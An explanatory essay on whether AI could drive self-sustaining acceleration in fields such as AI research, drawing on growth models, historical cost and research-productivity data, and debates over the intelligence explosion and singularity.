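# Which fields could AI accelerate without bound?

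## What it means for progress to accelerate without bound

Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising without added people, money or computing power from outside. It needs a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round, as when engineers use fast computers to design faster ones. Technology has many such loops, but most are weak because people still do most of the work, and improving the product does not increase the number of people. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that, since AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI and might one day do all of it. Some researchers expect similar loops in chip design, mathematics, software security, medicine, robot-run factories and eventually the whole economy. Others think the loops will speed up progress only temporarily. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because writers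 use "explosion" and "singularity" for kinds of growth that differ enormously after only a few years.

### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

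The conclusion does not follow without further assumptions. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be smaller still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the explosion can fail to arrive if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers recounts a parody of the argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teachers train other teachers, so a "superteacher" could train even better ones, starting a teaching explosion that would leave ordinary education far behind. Nobody expects this to happen, probably because pupils' brains set a limit. Whether AI has a comparable limit is an empirical question.

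The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized "singularity" as a word for all this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded", which Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Company leaders now use it loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in the summer of 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". At that time, people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

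### Four kinds of growth

Let A stand for how good a technology is: the speed of a chip, say, or the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given computer. The standard equation for a feedback loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k scales that speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly A's current level affects it. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, small differences in p soon lead to large differences in A.

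| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 18 months | A after 2 years | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.3 | after 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | infinite | after 2 years |

At p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, here a little over eight months. Above 1, doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many happen before a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The row for p = 1.1 looks much like exponential growth for two years, and anyone measuring A with realistic error would struggle to tell the two apart.

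A one-off speed-up changes k. If a new tool lets every researcher work ten times as fast, progress follows its old path at ten times the old speed and stays at that multiple. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year, with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion. But it would not change p, so we cannot infer p from a report that engineers have become three times as productive.

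If a technology doubles in 12 months, again in 6, again in 3 and so on, infinitely many doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months, so the model has a singularity at the end of the second year. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next one.

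Now let the doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, that is, 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They keep getting shorter for ever, and yet the sum has no limit. Ten doublings take 35 months, a hundred take 62, and there is no date by which all of them have happened. Growth like this overtakes every exponential and still never becomes singular. Ord's equation for it is

dA/dt = A log A

where A has to start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and nothing would move. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and it is finite on every date. Models that allow only powers of A skip this case, since any power above 1, however slightly, brings a singularity. The general test is to write the right-hand side as f(A) and add up the time that each small step upward takes:

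t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, there is a singularity at t*. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. Ord suggests that growth could follow this law if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because colleagues help one another a little. He concedes that in smooth equations like these, the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow.

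Hardly anyone who works with singular models believes that A will become infinite. The predicted date marks where the model must fail. World population is the best-known example. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports that the successive doublings since the year 0, from about 200 million people to about 6.4 billion, took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended this kind of curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares that forecast with a 2019 United Nations projection, in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The accelerating curve described many centuries of growth quite well but gave no useful forecast for 2026.

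### When a loop accelerates

The growth exponent is something one can build up from facts about research. The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of a single researcher. β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. λ (lambda) is the overlap penalty. It is at most 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff yields only 1.4 times the progress.

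In a field with β = 0.5, no overlap penalty (λ = 1) and a fixed staff, A appears on the right-hand side to the power 0.5, which is the slow case in the top row of the table. Employers in most fields have been hiring more people for decades, but a better chip does not itself produce more chip engineers.

Then let AI take over all of the research. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose derivation Ord follows, take A to be the efficiency of the AI, so that research labour equals computing power times efficiency, or L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With C held fixed the equation becomes

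dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent p has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. In the example it goes from 0.5 to 1.5, from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. An overlap penalty of λ = 0.5 would lower it to 1, which gives plain exponential growth. So p exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

Researchers often express the same condition through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The value of r is 1/β without an overlap penalty and λ/β with one. Forethought uses a numerical example to show why the dividing line is at 1. A system uses 200 units of input to make 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs reach 400, 1% growth takes 4 units. If output has doubled to 40, reinvesting a tenth of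 it keeps growth at 1%. If output has instead quadrupled to 80, growth rises to 2%, and if output quadruples again when inputs next double, growth rises to 4%.

Many fields could have r above 1 without accelerating. If r is 2 and the human workforce grows by 5% a year, performance keeps growing by about 10% a year. Acceleration starts when performance itself supplies the research effort, which requires full or nearly full automation. As long as some steps still need people, part of L does not grow with A.

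The same logic applies to loops with several links. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding the results across loops gives a total that plays the same role as p. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make an AI system 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% more capable system speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.8%. That loop contributes 0.4. If the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones contributes another 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth rate gradually falls. Elasticities change as a field develops, so a loop can cross the threshold in either direction.

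### The time one turn takes

All these equations treat growth as smooth, but real loops advance in steps. A company trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the company trains the successor. The time each cycle takes is the generation time, and Ord's most important result is about it.

If the generation time is fixed at six months, only finitely many turns of the loop fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date no matter how steeply the gains rise. For example, a loop that starts at 1 and adds A² at every turn gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It eventually outgrows any exponential, but it never reaches a singularity as the smooth equation dA/dt = A² does.

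A singularity requires the turns to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total duration is finite. Turns of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months that keep halving add up to 24 months, but turns of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where the nth turn takes 12/n months, have no finite total. If the turns shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the gains together have no upper limit. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In another, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, which is enough to produce a singularity.

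It is hard to see how real generation times could approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and developing a better way to train a large model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, and the gains from rewriting it would probably soon run out if nothing else changed. The path Ord finds plausible therefore has several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed, then accelerates while automation shortens the generations. When the generations can get no shorter, progress becomes a second, much steeper exponential, and it eventually levels off.

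A limited run of measurements cannot show whether a loop will reach a singularity. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the approach to a singularity, but that pattern never produces one, even if it continues forever. A run of weak results cannot rule one out either, because the condition depends on the whole future course of the loop, and later growth can make up for a slow stretch. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be a more direct measurement than most now in use.

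### Weak links

A weak link is a necessary step that improves slowly and so holds back the whole. Consider a research project that takes ten months, five for thinking and programming and five for an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI does them a thousand times as fast, the project takes just over five months. When half of a process cannot go faster, the whole can at most double in speed. In general, if a share s of the time becomes m times as fast, the total speed-up is

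1 / (1 − s + s/m)

Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, uses the more generous case in which nine-tenths of a process can go faster. Even then, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

The five-month experiment also sets a minimum generation time. That minimum rules out a singularity by itself, for the reason given above, but it still allows very fast growth. A technology that improved by half every five months would be nearly 130 times better after five years. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers can run many experiments side by side, replace some with simulations, or choose them better and so need fewer. Their ability to do this varies greatly between fields. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years leaves less room for it than a test of a computer program.

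### Do smarter designers make proportionally better designs?

Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful defence of Good's argument in *The Singularity*. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI smarter than the smartest human, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could interrupt this sequence. Even without such interruptions, the last stage depends on his proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

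How far intelligence grows depends heavily on whether the gains stay "proportionate". If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the infinite series ends about 21% above its starting point. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take almost 25 years at six months each and less than a year at one week each. To get a true singularity, Chalmers has to add that each generation is also twice as fast as the last, so that the time per generation shrinks as it does in Solomonoff's series.

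Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, over perhaps a hundred steps, but his evidence for it is thin. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections to this. First, the Turing case is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Second, the argument equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

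Chalmers answered the complaint about design ability by saying that the argument works for any capacity that helps to increase itself, such as programming skill, as long as increasing it also increases other useful capacities. He grants that how many others would increase is an open question. The economists' models leave out intelligence altogether. When A is efficiency, doubling A doubles the available research labour by definition, and what remains of the proportionality thesis is the value of r, which people can try to measure. However, such models describe a growing number of equally able researchers. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

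The objection about the single observation is still valid. It agrees with Ord's point that no series of measurements settles what a feedback loop will do later. By the same reasoning, today's weak feedback doesn't show that an explosion will never come. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis.

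Thorstad gives five broader arguments against an intelligence explosion: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow the whole process, progress runs into physical limits, and intelligence improves much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Some of these are stronger than others. Ideas do get harder to find in almost every field, but this only means that β is above zero, and a fully automated loop accelerates as long as β is below λ. For example, keeping computer chips improving at the same pace from 1971 to 2014 required research effort to grow eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Whether β is below λ has to be measured, and the results vary widely between technologies.

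The argument from hardware depends on the choice of scale. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord notes. The same gains can therefore count as linear or exponential. The test for a singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. The test can still mislead with certain measures. For example, a system can quite ordinarily stop making mistakes, and the average time between its mistakes then becomes infinite.

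Weak links and physical limits are the more serious obstacles. They mainly affect how far and how long an acceleration could run. The demand for extraordinary evidence is also strongest on this point, because Thorstad is criticising the claim that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. Much of his criticism would not apply to a shorter burst that improved AI a hundredfold and then stopped. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a philosophical defence of the hypothesis, argues along these lines that a weak version of it has much better arguments behind it than a strong version and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

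### Five questions for any field

One can put the same five questions to any field in which people expect AI to cause runaway progress.

1. Is there a loop? Fast progress is not enough. The field's own results have to make its next results easier to reach, either directly or by way of better AI. If AI speeds a field up and gets nothing back from it, the field moves at whatever pace AI sets.

2. How strong are the returns? This is the question of whether r is above 1, and it is the hardest to answer well. Estimates come from decades in which people did the research, and they may not carry over to millions of AI copies working at once, where the overlap penalty could be much larger.

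3. How long does one turn take? The relevant figure is the time from one improvement to the next improvement that builds on it, including construction, training and testing. A field with excellent returns and a ten-year turn will look calm for a long time.

4. What are the weak links? The thing to look for is a necessary step that stays slow when thinking becomes cheap, and then for ways around it. Laws, budgets and the habits of organisations can be weak links just as much as machines can.

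5. Where is the ceiling? Every accelerating curve is the early part of one that flattens. Long before a technology meets the laws of physics it may reach the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks or of the available training data, and growth that stops at one of those could end far below anything the word "singularity" suggests.

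## How unevenly technologies have improved in the past

Over the past half-century some technologies have become millions of times cheaper, while others cost about what they did a century ago. These gaps can last for decades, so one field can improve far more than the rest. It is harder to establish whether any field has accelerated, because a field can improve quickly without speeding up. Most measured rates of improvement look roughly steady, and where economists have measured the research effort behind them, people usually sustained them by doing more research each year.

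### Costs and patents

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examined yearly costs for 66 technologies in chemistry, genomics, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods and food, with no data after 2013. Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Costs fell at a statistically significant rate for 53 of the technologies. The other 13, including crude oil, gasoline and cane sugar, showed no reliable improvement.

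| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 18 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
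| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

At these rates, transistors became roughly a hundred million times cheaper over 38 years, while the cost of milk would have halved in the same time. After inflation, coal cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

To see how steady the rates are, Farmer and Lafond went back to each possible date in the past, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and projected it forward. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened. Their model is a random walk with drift:

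y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the technology's own constant rate and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a lucky year lowers costs permanently, but μ stays the same. With some carry-over of shocks from one year to the next, the model predicted the size of the forecast errors well. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic.

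This is decent evidence for steady rates, but the data are limited. The database contains only the costs researchers could find. Many of its chemical series stop in 1972 because they come from a single book, and its television prices don't account for improvements in quality. Most series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to distinguish a growth exponent of 1 from one of 1.1.

Most technologies have no cost series. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) used patents instead to estimate how fast they improve. It sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains, using the overlaps between two official classification systems. Earlier work on 30 technologies with known rates had found that a technology improves faster when its patents are more central in the network of patent citations, and the paper applied that relationship to all the other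 domains. The slowest domain was mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9% a year, which doubles performance every 37 years. The fastest was software for managing networks, at 228.8% a year, which more than triples performance annually. Software dominated the top of the list, but hardly anyone has measured its performance over long periods, so the highest estimates have the least data to check them against.

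### Computing, solar panels and DNA sequencing

Moore's law is usually stated as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate held from 1971 into the 2010s. Over longer periods, computers improved faster than exponentially, according to a data series by the economist William Nordhaus and later work on similar data, both cited by Farmer and Lafond. They conclude that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less. A likely reason for the acceleration is that inventors replaced the underlying machinery several times, moving from gears to relays, vacuum tubes and then transistors. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) also describes a shorter burst in the 1990s, when information technology prices fell faster.

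Computing is the best historical example of an accelerating technology. But it is weak evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because the number of people working on computers also grew enormously.

Solar panel prices fell quickly at first, then more slowly but at a steady rate. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 it cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less. The price fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, so it must have fallen by 16% or 17% a year from 1956 to 1980, if the single early price is right. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of the rest of a working installation had not fallen as fast.

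DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in the data, including computer hardware. Its progress was also the most erratic, with typical yearly fluctuations about as large as the trend. Much of the fall in cost came after about 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. This one change of method sped up improvement, but thirteen years of data are too few to establish that the faster trend was permanent.

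Some data on software progress are more recent. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which the AI evaluator METR published in August 2026, estimates that the chess program Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year on unchanging hardware from 2013 to 2026, with no acceleration. Gurobi, a program for solving planning and scheduling problems, became only about 1.4 times faster over four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. An earlier survey had found that some programs of this kind doubled in speed every year.

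### Wright's law

Time may not be the best thing to plot costs against. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright studied the cost of making aircraft and found that it depended on how many the factory had already built. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

c = c₁ y^(−α)

Here y is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first and α sets how fast costs fall. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of α, which means that every doubling of output cuts cost by 20%. If the 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800 and the 400th $640. After ten doublings, the cost is about $107.

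Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If that percentage is about 20% and cumulative output doubles every two years, costs fall steadily by about 11% a year, as they would under a version of Moore's law. If a factory makes the same number every year, each doubling takes longer than the last, so its costs fall more and more slowly. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice because output of most successful products has grown exponentially. In the forecasting tests of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and their errors were usually in the same direction.

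The Second World War is a better test because governments ordered far more weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. Singh and colleagues cite a study of that period which attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway.

Wright's law also contains a feedback loop. Lower prices bring more buyers, more sales bring more experience, and experience lowers prices again. Suppose a 1% lower price raises yearly sales by ε%. Yearly sales are then proportional to c^(−ε), so cumulative output follows

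dy/dt = k y^(αε)

This is the growth equation from the previous section, with a growth exponent of αε. For α = 0.32, acceleration requires ε to be above about 3.1. Halving the price would then raise sales more than eightfold and total spending more than fourfold. This might happen for a while with a new product, but it cannot continue for many halvings because the spending would outgrow people's incomes.

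### Why complicated designs improve slowly

McNerney and colleagues tried to explain why costs follow Wright's law and why α differs between technologies. In their model, a design has many parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version of it, which gives new random costs to that part and every part that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts goes down.

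Take a single independent part, whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, a random attempt is cheaper with probability c, and a successful attempt saves c/2 on average. The expected improvement per attempt is therefore

dc/dt = −c²/2

As the part gets cheaper, fewer attempts succeed and each success saves less. In the long run, the part's cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles.

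Interdependence makes this much worse. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten improves an independent part. If three linked parts each cost 0.1 and all change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. In general, if every change affects d parts, cost falls in the long run as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1 and d = 3, doubling the attempts cuts cost by about 21%, close to the typical value for Wright's law. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate.

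In real designs, some parts connect to many others and some to only a few. The part that is hardest to improve, even indirectly through changes to other parts, eventually makes up most of the cost and determines how fast the whole design improves. Progress then comes in rare, large steps.

If each attempt counts as one unit of research effort, this model also gives the returns to research, r. Performance, the inverse of cost, doubles 1/(γd) times when cumulative attempts double, so r = 1/(γd). For the independent part, r is exactly 1, the dividing line for a fully automated loop, and for three linked parts it is a third. However, the model assumes blind trial and error, while engineers choose which changes to try and can redesign a product so that fewer of its parts depend on one another. Transistors also had the unusual advantage that making them smaller made them faster, cheaper and more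 energy-efficient at once, so engineers did not have to trade one goal against another.

### How much research progress has required

None of this shows how much research went into each improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) is the main study of that question. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is spending on research and development divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. It represents how many of these workers the money could have hired, although part of the money went on equipment and materials. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of effective researchers would produce constant percentage growth.

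For computer chips, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. This gives the 18-fold growth in research effort from 1971 to 2014 mentioned in the previous section. Narrower or broader definitions of relevant research give growth of 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting only Intel and AMD gives 352-fold. In the main estimate, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by 35% a year (as a continuous rate). Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β, the measure of diminishing returns, of about 0.2.

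For the whole US economy, they used total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, but total factor productivity grew no faster, which implies a β of 3.4. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, rounds this to about 3.

| Field | Period | β | Returns to research, r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
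| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US listed companies | three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Doubling cumulative research effort would double transistor counts five times but raise corn yields by only 10% to 17%. Research productivity has generally declined, but there were exceptions. It rose in one of two estimates for cotton and in some cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may at first get easier to find in some fields. The productivity of cancer research later fell, and the number of new drugs per dollar of research has also fallen.

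Even chips improved at a steady rate only because research effort grew. Transistor counts rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014, but a β of 0.2 implies that they would have risen only about a thousandfold if the effective number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level.

### Disputes about the estimates

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object to measuring ideas as percentage improvements. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast with only 18 times as many researchers. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues switched to absolute gains for life expectancy but kept percentages for crop yields, even though yields had been rising in a straight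 line.

The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but the two results for chips do not conflict. When β is 0.2, each researcher's absolute contribution rises in proportion to A^0.8, while the percentage contribution falls in proportion to A^(−0.2). This is why Guzey and colleagues, who use the absolute measure, find an enormous gain, while Bloom and colleagues, who use the percentage measure, find an 18-fold decline. The choice of measure matters less for the economy as a whole, where β is above 1 and even the absolute gains per researcher shrink.

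The value of r also depends on the unit of performance. If one counts the transistors that fit along the edge of a chip of fixed size, rather than on its whole surface, each doubling becomes half a doubling and r drops from 5 to 2.5. For a feedback loop, the right unit measures what the technology contributes to its own research. AI efficiency contributes directly to AI research, while transistor counts and bushels of corn have no such direct connection to research in their fields.

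Measuring research effort is just as difficult. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, consider dividing one growth rate by another suitable only for rough estimates. Someone studying chess programs, for example, could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster. Advances in other fields also contribute to a technology's progress. Bloom and colleagues left out the price of light because they could not tell which research had lowered it. Erdil and colleagues find that often no measure of research effort predicts progress appreciably better than leaving research out of the equation.

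The estimate for corn depends heavily on this. Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* Clancy describes US agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. A constant absolute gain from constant effort means that β is 1, far below the 4.5 to 7.2 in the table. Clancy warns that the real calculation is less simple, but estimates for the same crop differ several-fold, which is a good reason not to rely on any single value of r.

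The newest challenge to the economy-wide figure comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked US census records of companies to their patents from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research had risen, and so had a count limited to breakthrough patents. Companies whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in growth that patents could not explain. If forces such as regulation or weaker competition were holding the economy back, the β of 3 reflects problems outside research. But patents cover only some ideas, and the rules and habits of patenting change.

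Despite all this, Clancy finds considerable agreement that, with few exceptions, constant percentage growth has required more and more research. Singh and colleagues cite one result that fits this pattern less well: performance can keep improving exponentially even when the number of patents in a field does not grow exponentially. However, patent counts are a poor measure of research effort.

### Could automated research break the pattern?

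The effective number of researchers has grown slowly, by about 7% a year in semiconductors and about 4% in the US economy as a whole. Jones argues that in the long run it can grow only as fast as the population. If machines replaced people in research, that limit would no longer apply, and Jones expects that growth could speed up.

The historical estimates suggest that the gaps between fields would widen. If AI doubled research effort every year in every field, a technology with r = 5 would double five times a year, while one with r = 0.3 would double about once every three years. Even the slower rate would be extraordinarily fast for a national economy.

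No field has expanded its research at such a rate, and there are good reasons to expect less progress. The effective researchers in these estimates include laboratories and materials, which cheap AI labour would not multiply. The overlap penalty is also likely to be larger when effort grows suddenly. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of published estimates that already finds it fairly strong. Within each product, the parts hardest to improve would dominate sooner.

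Faster progress in a field would also not necessarily be self-sustaining. A cheaper solar panel does very little to help anyone find the next improvement, so solar power would improve only as fast as the supply of AI researchers and the returns to research in that field allowed.

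## AI research carried out by AI

A better AI system can help build its successor, which makes AI research the most discussed candidate for self-sustaining acceleration. Companies also buy far more computers every year, which speeds up progress without any feedback from AI. To separate the two effects, researchers ask what would happen if the computers stayed the same and only the software improved. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls acceleration under these conditions a "software intelligence explosion". Software here means everything except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the training data, and the programs that let a finished model use tools.

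### One turn of the loop

Suppose AI can do all of a company's research. Copies of the current model propose changes to the training method, write the code and test each change in a small experiment. Most changes fail. The company uses the successful ones to train a new model on the same computers. The new model is more capable, or it is equally capable and needs less computing power, so more copies can work at once. Either way, the next round begins with more research effort than the last.

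Past gains in software have been fast enough to make this a serious possibility. Forethought collected estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance halved. It took about 15 months for image recognition, 4 for the game of Go, and 8 for training language models (with a 95% interval of 5 to 14). The cost of running a language model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that. Forethought settles on a halving time of six months for both training and running. At that pace, a fixed stock of computers could run four times as many AI researchers after one year and sixteen times as many after two. With full automation, progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research, were above 1.

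### The condition for acceleration

AI does not yet do all of the research, so a useful condition has to cover partial automation too. Cunningham and colleagues derive one with three factors. Without more people or computers, AI progress accelerates if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. They set r at 1 because the leading companies' staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled every year.

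Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

When r is 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Since a doubling corresponds to 4.5 points, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

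Nobody has measured that effect directly, and this estimate of a point's value is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, and the three factors multiply to roughly 0.56. Because that is less than one, progress would slow if the company stopped adding people and computers.

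The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. But the 9% figure is an average over a period that began when the tools barely helped. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The result also depends heavily on r. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. A value of 9% would exceed that threshold.

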